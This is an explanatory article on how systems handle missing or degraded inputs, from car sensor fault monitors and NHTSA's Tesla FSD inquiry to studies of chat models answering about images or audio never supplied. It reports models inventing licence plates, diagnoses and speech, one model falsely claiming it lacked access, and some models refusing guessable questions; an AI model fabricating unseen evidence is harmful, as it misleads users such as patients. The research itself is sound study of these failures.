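A separate program, the fault monitor, can check the sensors without relying on the detector. To detect a dead LiDAR, it only has to check whether each sweep arrives on time and contains a plausible number of points.

Frozen data is harder to detect. Yu and colleagues describe systems in which the car's computer keeps passing on the last frame, in rare cases for more than a minute. As with the Mars helicopter's failed inclinometer, checking that data has arrived is not enough, so the monitor also has to compare timestamps or check whether the contents have stopped changing. When half of the LiDAR frames repeated the previous one, TransFusion's mAP fell to 33.4, half its normal score.

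Once the monitor finds a fault, the car can warn the driver, ask the driver to take over, or slow down and stop by itself. A warning may be enough if the driver is watching the road and can intervene at once. If the driver is allowed to look away, the car has to keep driving until the driver responds. If nobody responds, or nobody is on board, the car can only make a controlled stop.

Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h). If the monitor takes half a second to confirm the fault and the driver takes four seconds to respond, the car covers 135 metres before the driver does anything. If the car instead brakes gently by itself at 3 metres per second squared, it needs 10 seconds and 150 metres to stop. While braking, it has to stay in its lane and avoid other vehicles using its remaining sensors.

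A detector that works without LiDAR may not be good enough to finish the journey, but it could help the car stop without hitting anything. The fusion detectors that Yu and colleagues tested could not have done this, because they returned no objects. A car needs both the monitor and a detector that works without LiDAR, because they do different jobs.

### Tesla's cameras and reduced visibility

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is examining how well one such monitoring system works in practice. The system monitors the cameras used by Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's driver-assistance software, which the driver must supervise. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), FSD relies only on cameras to detect and respond to the road ahead. Tesla began to move from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021, and introduced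 software to detect when the cameras' view was too poor.

The inquiry concerns degraded rather than missing input, because the cameras keep sending pictures in glare, fog or dust. The software has to determine from those pictures whether the view is good enough. If its standard is too strict, the car warns or brakes for harmless haze, and if too lenient, the car drives on without detecting the vehicle ahead. A second kind of sensor could reveal the problem by detecting an object that the cameras miss, but FSD has no such cross-check.

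NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) in October 2024 and upgraded it to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026. By then it had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes it reviewed, FSD did not detect that its view was impaired, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the impact. FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. According to Tesla's analysis, a later update to the detection software might have affected three of the nine crashes.

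These findings show that the system can fail, but not how often. NHTSA selected the cases because they were crashes, and it does not report how many times FSD recognised poor visibility and gave a timely warning. The crash count may also be too low, because Tesla described limits in its data and labelling that NHTSA believes could have led to under-reporting.

On 2 July 2026, the regulator sent Tesla a detailed list of questions, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). It divides the response to poor visibility into intervals that Tesla must report:

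- from the moment an obstruction comes into view until the software recognises it
- from recognition until the software decides to stay engaged or hand over control
- from first detection until any alert to the driver
- from the alert until the software disengages

The letter also includes questions about what the car does at or before disengagement, including whether it slows, brakes or steers. These questions matter because a correct alert may come too late for the driver to act. A system could detect every case of glare and still fail if the second or third interval were too long.

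In 2024, Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. In its letter, NHTSA asks why, and whether Tesla tested how the change affected drivers' ability to notice the alert and intervene. It also asks what Tesla has done since April 2023 to reduce false detections of poor visibility and the needless braking they cause. Fewer false alarms could make drivers take the remaining alerts more seriously, but could also mean that the software misses more real cases, so NHTSA requests counts of both kinds of error.

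NHTSA also asked for the material behind an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to the limits of a camera-only system. The title alone does not show that radar would have prevented any of the nine crashes.

Tesla's reply was due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA (2026) estimates that the engineering analysis covers 3,203,754 vehicles, up from about 2.4 million in the preliminary evaluation. The July letter still refers to an "alleged defect". In October, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) described the investigation as ongoing.

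## Chat models asked about an image that was never attached

A car's fault monitor can detect a dead LiDAR because the next sweep is always due within a fraction of a second. Chat assistants don't receive images on a schedule, and many messages have none, so a message without one looks normal. If someone asks about an X-ray and the upload fails, the model receives only the text, and in most tests so far it has answered as if the X-ray were there.

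### Why the software does not halt

A language model processes a message as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. Developers commonly add a vision encoder so that the model can accept pictures. The encoder turns a picture into vectors of the same size and places them in the sequence beside the words. If a picture takes up 1,000 places and a question takes up 20, the sequence has 1,020 vectors with the picture and 20 without it. The same weights process both sequences, because the model has to handle messages of any length.

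The tumour networks halted when given three scans because their first layer had a fixed place for each of four. A chat model of this kind has no fixed place for an image, so it runs without an error and needs no placeholder when the image is missing. Attention divides its weights among the words alone. Other networks get the same result by masking the missing input with a score of minus infinity. The computation therefore works without the image, and the problem is how the model has learned to answer when it receives only words.

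A check for an empty attachment field is easy to write, and it is enough in an app that always needs a photo. In a general assistant the field is often legitimately empty, so the software also has to determine whether the question needs an image. For example, it has to distinguish "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?", which needs one, from "What causes a rib fracture?"

### The Phantom-0 test

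The second question comes from a test in *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026), which introduced that word for the behaviour. The paper distinguishes a mirage from an ordinary hallucination, in which a model adds false details to an input it has, for example by mentioning a bicycle that is not in a street photo. In a mirage, the model describes the street without having received any photo, and everything it says afterwards rests on an input that does not exist. A mirage can still be correct if the model guesses right.

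Their test, Phantom-0, has 200 open-ended questions about pictures, ten in each of 20 categories that range from chest X-rays and birds to licence plates and circuit diagrams. The researchers sent each question as text alone, with no further instructions. Where a question also made sense without a picture, such as one about the phase of the moon, they added "Answer based on the image." GPT-5 then judged whether each response mentioned the missing image or expressed uncertainty, and

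mirage rate = 100% − share of responses that did either.

The tests covered GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 from OpenAI, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro from Google, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 from Anthropic, some at more than one level of reasoning effort. Every model had a mirage rate above 60% when averaged over the categories.

The models often invented very specific details. Gemini 3 Pro gave "BYR 3342" as the number on a Texas licence plate and 98 as the number of people in a crowd. When asked which tissue a microscope slide showed, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle, each with a description of the cells. Gemini 3 Pro identified the language of a newspaper as Spanish at one reasoning setting and Chinese at another.

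The rates rose when Asadi and colleagues added the instruction "Base your statements on the visual evidence in the data," which is similar to those commonly used in evaluations. Most models then produced mirages 90 to 100% of the time. An engineer might add that sentence to keep a model's answers close to the picture, and it may well work when a picture is attached, but it wrongly implies that visual evidence exists when the picture is missing.

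Most of these results come from calling the models through their programming interfaces (APIs). In the companies' own chat apps, the models acknowledged a missing picture more often, which the researchers attribute to safeguards in the apps. But when the researchers began the message with "Number of attachments: 1", the apps produced mirages about as often as the APIs did. A real system could easily produce this false line, for example if one program counts the attachments and another loses the file.

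The judge may misclassify some responses. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) used the same judging instructions with a smaller model, GPT-4o mini, and compared its verdicts with human labels on 420 responses. GPT-4o mini found 96% of the responses that humans had labeled mirages, but only 48% of the responses it called mirages had that label from humans. The test included real pictures that did not match the question, and a judge that reads only the response cannot tell when a model is describing the picture it received. Phantom-0 has no pictures, so that mistake cannot occur there, but the comparison is a reason to treat the exact rates with some caution.

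The models in the Phantom-0 test date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not hold for their successors. Within the test, some recent versions had higher average rates than older ones. Ahmed and colleagues found fewer mirages in larger versions of Qwen2.5-VL, a family of open models. When shown black or mismatched pictures, the versions with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters produced mirages in 45%, 39% and 28% of their responses.

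### Diagnoses from scans that do not exist

Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe a medical image and give a final diagnosis, to see what it would invent when free to invent anything. They attached no image but told the model in every request that they had. They asked about five kinds of image (a skin mole, an ECG, a brain MRI, a chest X-ray and a pathology slide) and repeated each request 200 times with a different random seed, the number that starts the model's random choices.

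"Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most frequent individual answers, but diseases together outnumbered these answers. The most common diseases included melanoma, carcinoma and STEMI, a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. A patient whose photo of a mole failed to upload could therefore receive a diagnosis of skin cancer.

The experiment covers only one model, and the wording of the request probably contributed to the bias. The request was for a diagnosis, and people who ask about "my skin mole" are often worried about it. In the published Phantom-0 examples, GPT-5 wrote a complete report on a chest X-ray that was never attached and found nothing wrong. That mistake could be just as harmful, because a patient with pneumonia might not seek help.

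### High scores without the pictures

Asadi and colleagues tested whether models need the images to do well on benchmarks for visual understanding. They ran four models on six benchmarks with and without the images. On average, the models kept 70 to 80% of their accuracy when the images were missing.

For three of the models and three of the benchmarks, the paper gives the number of questions answered correctly without images, from which the accuracy can be calculated. Each cell of the table shows the percentage correct without images, followed by the percentage correct with them.

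| Benchmark | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 43.8 / 61.5 | 44.9 / 63.5 | 32.1 / 68.8 |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 43.9 / 65.5 | 49.2 / 65.9 | 37.9 / 77.8 |
| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | 47.9 / 76.0 | 49.6 / 68.0 | 44.6 / 81.0 |

Without the images, GPT-5.1 kept 71% of its accuracy on MicroVQA and Gemini 3 Pro kept 47%. On both medical benchmarks, Gemini 3 Pro gained more from the images than it had scored without them, which conflicts with the paper's statement that every model scored more without images than it gained from them. Gemini 3 Pro still invents images that were never attached, even though it evidently makes heavy use of the ones it receives.

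The share of accuracy a model keeps without images also includes lucky guesses. VQA-RAD, another of the six benchmarks, consists of yes-or-no questions about radiology images. A model that answers 75% of them correctly with the images and guesses at random without them would score about 50% without them, keeping two thirds of its accuracy. On MicroVQA, which has five options per question, random guessing gives 20%. GPT-5.1 scored 23.8 points above that level without images and 41.5 points above it with them, so it kept 57% of its above-chance accuracy.

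Because several of the prompts required the model to choose exactly one answer, these runs measure how well it can answer from the text alone rather than how readily it invents a picture. Sui and colleagues' tests of text-only models measured much the same thing. Asadi and colleagues built a text-only model for chest X-ray questions. They took a small language model that cannot process images and trained it on 100,000 questions and answers from a benchmark called ReXVQA, without the X-rays. On the benchmark's unpublished test questions, it outperformed every multimodal model in the comparison and beat the radiologists' average by more than 10%, evidently by relying on patterns in the questions and answer options.

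### Told to guess, GPT-5.1 did worse

A further experiment compared two ways of leaving out the image. In the first, GPT-5.1 received only the usual prompt and question. In the second, the prompt also stated that "the image has been removed for this question" and told the model to take its best guess. GPT-5.1 had the same information about the case both times, but its accuracy was lower on all three benchmarks with the second prompt. On MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 subjects, it did worse in 23, better in five and the same in two.

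Asadi and colleagues infer that the model reasons cautiously from the question's text when told that the image is missing, but otherwise answers as if it had the image and picks up hidden regularities of the benchmark. This fits their other finding that just naming the dataset in the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images, which means that model had probably learned some of the datasets' patterns in training.

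The comparison involves only one model, though, and the added instruction told the model that the image was missing but also asked for a guess and a written reason, either of which could affect accuracy. The result still matters to people who build benchmarks, because they commonly ask a model to guess without the image and discard the questions it gets right. If models do better when nobody mentions the missing image, that filter leaves in many questions that a model can answer without the image.

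### What the training loss rewards

Ahmed and colleagues trace mirages to how developers train these models. In training, the model receives a picture V and a question Q and assigns a probability to each possible answer. The loss for one example is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the right answer A, so the loss is near zero when the model is confident in the right answer and large when it is confident in a wrong one.

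Take the question "What colour is the banana?" and suppose that the banana is yellow in 95% of the training photos and green in the rest. A model that uses the photo can give the right colour a probability of 1 every time, for a loss of 0. The best that a model can do without using the photo is to answer yellow with a probability of 0.95 and green with 0.05. Its loss is 0.07 bits on the yellow bananas and 4.32 on the green ones, and the average is

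0.95 × 0.07 + 0.05 × 4.32 ≈ 0.29 bits.

A model that has learned nothing and assigns equal probability to eight colours has a loss of 3 bits. Learning from the words alone removes about 2.7 bits, and using the photo removes only the remaining 0.29.

Their Proposition 1 generalises the example. The gap in average loss between the best model that uses the picture and the best one that ignores it is exactly

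I(A; V | Q) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V),

where H is entropy, the uncertainty about the answer that remains once the quantities after the bar are known. The left side, called conditional mutual information, is how much the picture reveals about the answer to someone who already knows the question. It is 0.29 bits for the bananas. For a traffic light that is red in half the photos and green in the other half, it would be a full bit.

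The proof for this part applies to ideal models trained on unlimited data. It shows that ignoring the picture hurts performance only slightly when the question gives most of the answer away, but not that real models ignore pictures. A model that uses the picture still has an advantage if the picture adds any information, and the benchmark results confirm that models gain from images. Gu and colleagues found a related effect in medical diagnosis, where an informative note left the image weights undertrained.

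Proposition 1 also does not cover missing images. A model could make full use of every image it receives and still describe a made-up one when no image is attached.

### What training never shows

Proposition 2 covers that case. If no training example asks about a picture without supplying the right one, the model's response to such a question has no effect on the loss. The same is true of input combinations that never occur in training with modality dropout. This half of the proposition follows directly from the premise.

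Commercial chat models may have seen some examples of missing images in training. On Phantom-0 they sometimes mentioned the missing image or expressed doubt, so something in their training must have taught them to, whether it was examples of failed uploads or more general training in caution. The high mirage rates suggest that they had too little of this training.

The second half of the proposition is an assumption, which Ahmed and colleagues introduce with the word "Suppose". They suppose that the model fills the gap by averaging over the pictures that usually go with the question:

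p(answer | question, no image) = Σ p(answer | question, v) × p(v | question),

where the sum runs over possible pictures v. For the bananas, this gives yellow a probability of 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95. The model answers "yellow", as it would with a typical photo in front of it. In effect it has imputed the picture from the text.

They then simplify further and replace the average with the single most likely picture. That makes little difference for bananas but a large one for X-rays. Suppose that of the chest X-rays that come with the question "What does this show?", 30% are normal, 25% show pneumonia, 25% show fluid around the lungs and 20% show a nodule. A model that always imputed the most likely picture, a normal X-ray, would never report a disease. A model that followed the average would report a disease 70% of the time, even though "normal" would be its most frequent single answer.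 Gemini 3 Pro's 200 repeated answers had roughly this second pattern, so the average describes them better than the most likely picture does.

The average may also explain the bias towards disease. People tend to publish medical images because they show something noteworthy, so the images that usually accompany a medical question show more disease than is typical of patients in a waiting room.

Ahmed and colleagues have an experiment that fits their account. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B further on questions with the correct pictures only, then tested it with pictures that were black or did not match the question. Mirages rose from 44.7% of responses to 96.4%, and from 72.4% to 100% for the black pictures alone. More practice on complete cases had made the model worse at incomplete ones. (Their remedy adds such cases to the training data, with a refusal as the correct answer.)

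However, if the extra training used examples with short answers, it may also have taught the model to leave out the sentence in which it would have mentioned the problem. Instructing the original model to answer directly, without any extra training, raised its mirage rate from 44.7% to 89.9%. The experiment is also not quite the same test as Phantom-0, because it used a black picture as a placeholder, while the models in Phantom-0 received no picture.

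### An imagined picture or a habit of words

If the pictures that the imputation formula averages over match those in the training data, the sum equals p(answer | question), which is what the best text-only model computes. A model that builds an internal stand-in for the banana photo then gives the same answers, with the same probabilities, as a model that has only learned to associate "banana" with "yellow". Researchers can't tell the two apart by their outputs, so they have to examine the models' internals.

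In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) asked two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, about images that were never attached. They propose that mirages, in which a model answers as if it had seen an image, have two separate mechanisms. In the first, called *spurious image*, the model internally represents visual content it never received. In the second, called *textual bias*, it answers from the wording without forming such a representation.

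They used a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict something about a model's behaviour from its activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. They ran each question with its image and without it. If the two responses gave the same answer in similar words, they labelled the response given with the image as mirage-like, reasoning that the image had made no difference. If the model objected to the missing image, they labelled the response given with the image as not mirage-like. They also reworded each question four times and looked for cases where the rewording alone changed the label, which gave them pairs with the same image and nearly the same text but different labels.

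The table shows how often a linear probe trained on these pairs predicted the label correctly. The last column gives the result for a classifier that used only the words of the response. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

| Model and benchmark | Probe on activations | Classifier on words |
|---|---|---|
| Ovis2.5, VQA-RAD | 75.0% | 61.9% |
| Ovis2.5, MMMU-Pro | 65.0% | 57.7% |
| Ovis2.5, MedXpertQA | 68.0% | 66.7% |
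| Qwen3-VL, VQA-RAD | 72.0% | 59.1% |
| Qwen3-VL, MMMU-Pro | 57.8% | 54.8% |
| Qwen3-VL, MedXpertQA | 57.2% | 45.5% |

The activations therefore contain some information about mirages beyond the choice of words, though not much in several rows. Another kind of probe, which used the difference between the activations with and without the image, reached up to 97%. That figure is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers had assigned the labels by comparing those same two runs. The probe also used activations from the response itself, so it may partly have detected whether the response without the image contained an objection.

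The evidence for two mechanisms comes from differences between benchmarks. The probes worked best on VQA-RAD, where GPT-5 mini rated 98% of the questions that led to mirages as needing the image. The share was 58% in MMMU-Pro and 50% in MedXpertQA. For Ovis2.5, the wording of the questions also made the correct answer more probable on average in MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA, but less probable in VQA-RAD. Ben-Levi and colleagues conclude that mirages on VQA-RAD are mostly spurious images. They argue that both mechanisms occur on the other two benchmarks, which makes the signal harder for a single probe to find.

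One of the researchers' own checks counts against this. If a mixture of mechanisms were the problem, probes trained only on questions that need the image should have done better, but they reached just 58%. The researchers respond that people and models may need an image for different things. They describe the two mechanisms as a hypothesis and their evidence as correlational. The probes also read activations from runs in which the image was present, so their results are not direct evidence of what happens when it is missing. A stronger test would change the suspected representation inside the model and check whether the mirage disappears.

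The two accounts are fairly compatible. A textual bias is the text-only solution of Proposition 1, and a spurious image would be a literal form of the imputation in Proposition 2. If both exist, cleaning up benchmarks and training questions would reduce the mirages caused by textual bias but not those caused by spurious images.

### Questions about a silent soundtrack

Models that accept video with sound make a similar mistake. Chen, Chakka and colleagues (2025), in *Some Modalities are More Equal Than Others*, collected 658 short clips in which the source of the sound is visible, such as a ringing church bell. They replaced the sound with silence and asked models to pick from a list the class that best described the sound in the video. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite still picked the original sound in 59.2% of cases and Qwen2.5-Omni-7B in 46.6%.

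The models had evidently named the sound that a visible object would normally make. Another test supports this explanation. When the researchers replaced each clip's sound with that of a different clip, for example pairing a church bell with barking, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite identified the sound correctly in only 1 to 4% of cases. It was using the picture to answer questions about sound even when the clip had sound, which explains why muting the clips reduced its performance so little.

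The clips made such guesses easy, because the researchers had kept only those in which sight and sound agree. The prompt also listed the classes, and choosing from a list is a weaker claim than describing a sound freely. In the reverse test, with black frames and the original sound, most models similarly named the visible object from its sound. PandaGPT, an older model, instead produced incoherent output, which may be safer for the user because nobody would mistake it for an answer.

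In a related case, the model receives a recording that does not contain what the question asks about. In *HalluAudio*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) played models recordings without speech and asked what the speaker says. Ten of the eleven models answered correctly at most 8.4% of the time. In one published example, the recording was noise. GPT-4o's audio version produced a sentence about rising tuition costs in higher education, and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered, "She asked if I had seen the movie."

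The eleventh model, LLaMA-Omni2, scored 99.9%, but it may not have recognised the noise. In the same example, it replied that it had no access to the recording, which was false. A model that often says this would score well on recordings without speech even if it couldn't tell that speech was missing.

### A model that kept to the input it had

A model can avoid mirages even if it was never trained with missing inputs. In *AVRT*, Araujo, Bhati and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Qwen2.5-Omni to reason about pictures and sound together. They took written reasoning from two teacher models, one given only the video and the other only the audio, and had a language model merge it into a single explanation. The Qwen models learned from these explanations, then from their successes and failures on further questions.

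The researchers then tested the model with silent audio or blank video. In the example they publish, it described the picture without inventing sounds when the audio was silent, and discussed the sounds without inventing clothing or positions when the video was blank. On OmniBench, a set of questions that combine pictures and sound, the 3-billion-parameter version scored 56.3% with both inputs, 45.8% with the picture alone and 41.9% with the sound alone.

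The model's training included no examples with a missing input, so by the reasoning of Proposition 2, it did not determine how the model would respond to one. The model did not fill the gap with a likely sound or picture, which is what the second half of the proposition assumes a model will do. One possible reason is that its training explanations kept the two sources apart, with phrases such as "From the audio" before each piece of evidence. The researchers did not test whether this was the reason, and they warn that the behaviour may depend on the prompt and that the model may sometimes refer to an input it lacks.

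A single example is weak evidence, and the model's answer in this one was wrong when the sound was missing. Araujo and colleagues do not mention any warning to the user that the sound was missing. Without such a warning, the user may not notice a wrong answer, even from a model that invents nothing.

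## Whether a model can say what a missing input would change

A system can easily check whether a film poster is missing, but deciding whether the poster is worth requesting also requires knowing whether it would change the answer. The obvious approach is to ask the model. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim, 2026) tests whether vision-language models, which accept both text and pictures, can make this judgment correctly.

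### How the test works

Suppose a model has to name a film's genres and has only the plot summary. The test then has four steps:

1. The prompt tells the model that it has not received the poster.
2. In a single response, the model gives its genres, the genres it would give if it also had the poster, and a verdict of "sufficient" or "insufficient" on the plot summary.
3. In a separate run, the researchers supply both the summary and the poster and ask only for the genres.
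4. They compare the answers.

The model only has to judge how much the poster matters. Models that produce mirages fail at a different task, which is noticing that an input is missing.

*Predicted change* is the share of cases in which the model's forecast differs from its current answer. *Executed change* is the share in which its answer with both inputs actually differs from its current answer. The verdicts get two scores of their own:

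precision = "insufficient" verdicts where the answer changed / all "insufficient" verdicts

recall = "insufficient" verdicts where the answer changed / all cases where the answer changed

Here is an invented example with ten films.

| Films | Model predicts a change | Verdict on the summary | Answer changes with the poster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Insufficient | Yes |
| 2 | No | Insufficient | Yes |
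| 3 | No | Insufficient | No |
| 4 to 7 | No | Sufficient | Yes |
| 8 to 10 | No | Sufficient | No |

Predicted change is 10% and executed change is 60%. The model judged the summary insufficient for three films and was right about two, so its precision is 67%. Six answers changed, so its recall is 2/6, or 33%. The precision is only slightly better than chance, because 60% of the answers changed and "insufficient" verdicts assigned at random would be right that often. Films 4 to 7 are the silent failures, where the model judged the summary sufficient and then changed its answer.

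### Eighty comparisons

Javadov and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and eight open models, four each from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families. The models did four tasks:

- **Film genres:** 300 films from MM-IMDb, each with a plot summary and a poster.
- **Parity:** deciding whether a mathematical function is even, odd or neither, from its formula or its graph.
- **Max-flow:** calculating how much can flow through a network of one-way links with limited capacities, from a table of numbers or a drawing.
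- **Driving:** 55 multiple-choice questions about nuScenes scenes, with the six cameras split into two sets of three.

Ten models, four tasks and two choices of which input to withhold make 80 combinations. The table shows the median percentage for each task.

| Task | Predicted change | Executed change | "Insufficient" verdicts | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film genres | 9.6 | 70.1 | 11.6 | 77.6 | 13.9 |
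| Max-flow | 0.0 | 34.4 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Driving | 1.8 | 28.7 | 16.5 | 100.0 | 58.6 |
| Parity | 0.0 | 7.4 | 0.1 | 29.4 | 0.0 |

In 78 of the 80 combinations, answers changed more often than the model had predicted. In the other two, restoring the input changed no answers. The 100% precision for max-flow means little, because the models hardly ever gave an "insufficient" verdict on that task.

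On parity and max-flow, the two inputs carry the same information, so a perfect solver would need only one of them. The models that predicted no change would have been right about such a solver, but they were wrong about their own performance because most of them read text much better than pictures. Gemma 4 E2B, the smallest model, solved 71.9% of the max-flow problems from the table and 21.9% from the drawing. Like the tumour network that failed without FLAIR, it relied on an input that the task doesn't require.

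Javadov and colleagues also gave the models both inputs and asked what they would have answered from each one alone. For the films, the models' claims implied that they had needed both inputs in 14.3% of cases, but neither input alone reproduced the answer in 38.0%. The models were better at locating evidence they already had. Each driving question is labeled with the camera that supports its answer, and when a model's claims singled out one set of cameras, that set included the right camera 97.3% of the time.

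### How much of the change comes from the missing input

The film result looks the most dramatic, but the models' genre lists are also unstable. Steps 2 and 3 use different prompts, so Javadov and colleagues repeated the comparison for the eight open models, using the same short prompt for both. They also measured how often an answer changed when they kept the input the same and switched from the short prompt to the one that asks for a self-assessment.

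| Task | Predicted change | Change after restoring the input | Change after switching the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film genres | 8.8 | 60.6 | 59.8 |
| Max-flow | 0.0 | 26.0 | 17.4 |
| Driving | 0.9 | 26.2 | 19.0 |
| Parity | 0.0 | 6.7 | 4.2 |

Switching the prompt changed the genres about as often as restoring the missing poster or summary did, so many of the changed answers may reflect sensitivity to any change in the input. Javadov and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate this sensitivity from the effect of the restored information. The models still failed to predict their own answers, but if an answer changes that easily, the change is a poor reason to have someone look for a missing poster.

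Supplying the wrong film's poster and counting the changed answers would help separate the two effects. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) dealt with the problem differently. They asked models whether a given edit to a prompt would change their behaviour, then measured each edit's effect over 30 responses and filtered out behaviour that shifts with trivial rewording. Javadov and colleagues took only one response per condition.

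The film task also uses a strict definition of change, since adding or dropping a single genre counts. When the researchers instead treated two lists as the same if they shared at least three quarters of their combined genres, executed change for the open models fell from 72.1% to 62.9%. With a threshold of one half, it fell to 22.1%, though a model could then double its list of genres without this counting as a change. Predicted change was lower, at 6.5% and 0.4% respectively.

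Supplying a missing input can also change a model's answer for the worse. With the short prompt, GPT-5.6 Terra solved 81.3% of the max-flow problems from the table alone, but only 62.5% with the drawing added. A model that correctly predicted that the drawing would change its answer would often have been asking for something that misled it. The driving questions are the clearest case where the missing information mattered, since accuracy was a median of 27.9 points higher with the set of cameras that contained the deciding view than with the other set.

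### The wording of the question, and time to reason

The self-assessment prompt told the model that repeating its answer was expected whenever the missing input would add nothing, and this cue may have kept the predictions low. The researchers tried four other wordings on Qwen3.5 27B and Gemma 4 31B. Deleting the cue raised the median predicted change on the films from 10.3% to 32.0%, compared with an executed change of 68.8%. On parity and max-flow, the median prediction stayed at zero under every wording. Across the four wordings, executed change was higher than predicted change in 52 of 64 combinations, equal in eight and lower in four. The cue therefore widened the gap on the films but was not its main cause.

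Most of the results also come from models with their reasoning mode turned off, so they answered without first working through the problem at length. With reasoning on, the two smaller Qwen3.5 models often ran out of space before reaching an answer. Javadov and colleagues could fairly compare reasoning on and off only for the two smallest Gemma 4 models. The median gap between executed and predicted change across the four tasks fell only slightly, from 42.1 to 40.9 points.

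Reasoning helped in one situation, raising Gemma 4 E2B's recall from 6.2% to 58.1% when the model had a film's poster but not its plot summary. An alert would be most useful in cases like this, because a poster often doesn't make the genre clear. The model's precision was 94.6%, but 92.5% of its answers changed, so even with reasoning its verdicts were barely more precise than random ones. Nobody has yet repeated the test with reasoning on the larger models, so these results may not describe an assistant that reasons before it answers.

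Size alone made no consistent difference in this test. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger language models were better at editing a text so that their own decision about it changed. But those models had the whole text, while a model without the poster has to predict its response to something it has never received.

### Teaching a model when to hold back

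Other researchers have asked whether a model recognises that its evidence falls short, rather than whether it can predict its own next answer. *OneScene-Bench* (2026) tests how well models combine several views of a scene, and includes a run with no images. In that run, Gemma-4-31B refused 293 of 300 questions about spatial relations but only 21 of 700 counting questions. Three other models refused none of the questions.

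Nguyen, Chowdhury and Das (2026), in *Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision–Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, built a much larger driving test than the 55 questions above. Their main test set has 2,830 questions, each in two versions. In one, the pictures contain everything needed to justify the answer. In the other, they lack something essential, such as the earlier frames that show whether a car is moving, and the correct response is to abstain. Five untrained models answered anyway in 30% to 71% of these cases. With full evidence, Qwen3-VL-8B answered 83.2% of the motion questions correctly, but it got both versions right for only 1.1% of the motion questions.

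Training two of the models on paired examples cut the share of unsupported answers from 30.4% to 0.4% for Gemma-4-12B and from 50.7% to 1.7% for Qwen3-VL-8B. Their accuracy with full evidence also rose, from 67.3% to 81.5% for Gemma and from 54.8% to 84.2% for Qwen, so they were not simply refusing every question. But the training and test questions came from the same dataset and followed the same construction rules. The models may have learned what this benchmark counts as enough evidence, which might not carry over to a different car or a different kind of question.

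A model that only chooses between answering and abstaining also wastes partial evidence. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,721 questions about short videos for *Out of Sight, Not Out of Clues* and sorted them into answerable, guessable and unanswerable. Asked plainly, Qwen3-VL-8B refused 10.6% of the unanswerable questions. When the prompt allowed an answer, a guess or a refusal, it refused 86.8% of them, so it could often recognise missing evidence but usually didn't say so unless prompted. With that prompt, it also refused 51.3% of the guessable questions, where the video contained useful clues.

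Standard refusal training made that second problem worse, and the model refused 91.6% of the guessable questions. When the researchers instead trained it to give hedged guesses to these questions, it did so correctly for 40.4% of them, up from 1.6%. A model trained this way could give a provisional answer and request the missing footage instead of only refusing.

Removing the video had no consistent effect on refusals. With the plain prompt, GPT-6.1 Terra refused 47.9% of the unanswerable questions when it had the video and 5.2% when it didn't. A version of Qwen3-VL-8B that reasons before it answers refused 26.5% with the video and 42.6% without it.

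Models could also be trained to make the prediction that Javadov and colleagues tested. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict how prompt edits would change their own behaviour, and the models also improved on kinds of prompt that were not in the training data. They say the prediction is not useful in itself, since anyone with access to the model can make the edit and look at the result. But it would be useful for a missing input, because nobody can run that experiment until the input arrives. Past cases with complete inputs could supply the training examples.

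### When the missing input is a medical test

A wrong prediction about what a missing input would change matters more when the input is a medical test, such as a lumbar puncture. In *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis*, Kamalov (2026) studied a model that estimates whether someone with mild cognitive impairment will develop Alzheimer's disease within three years. For 40 patients with complete records, Kamalov withheld every combination of four tests (an MRI scan, a PET scan, a spinal fluid test and a genetic test). Language models wrote reports for the doctor, which often included a claim about whether a missing test would change the estimate. Kamalov checked these claims by restoring the test and seeing whether the estimated risk moved by at least ten percentage points.

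Three open models from the Qwen2.5 family made the opposite mistake to the one that Javadov and colleagues found. They claimed that a missing test would change the estimate in 71% of cases, but restoring the test changed it in only 26% of all cases. Claude Sonnet 5.5 claimed a change in 24% of cases, and the actual rate was 17%. An important difference between the two studies is that these language models were describing another program's prediction, not their own. Still, a doctor who acted on the open models' claims would have ordered many tests that did not change the estimate.

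When a report template required a statement about each missing test, the open models' claims were right 40.5% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5.5's were right 81.5% of the time. On the pooled figures, always saying that the test would not change the estimate would have been right in about 74% of cases for the open models and 83% for Claude Sonnet 5.5.

Kamalov then added a program that checked each claim and sent wrong ones back for revision, which raised accuracy to 69.4% for the open models and 99.9% for Claude Sonnet 5.5. But the program checked the claims by restoring the withheld test, so a hospital could not use it for a patient who has never had a PET scan.

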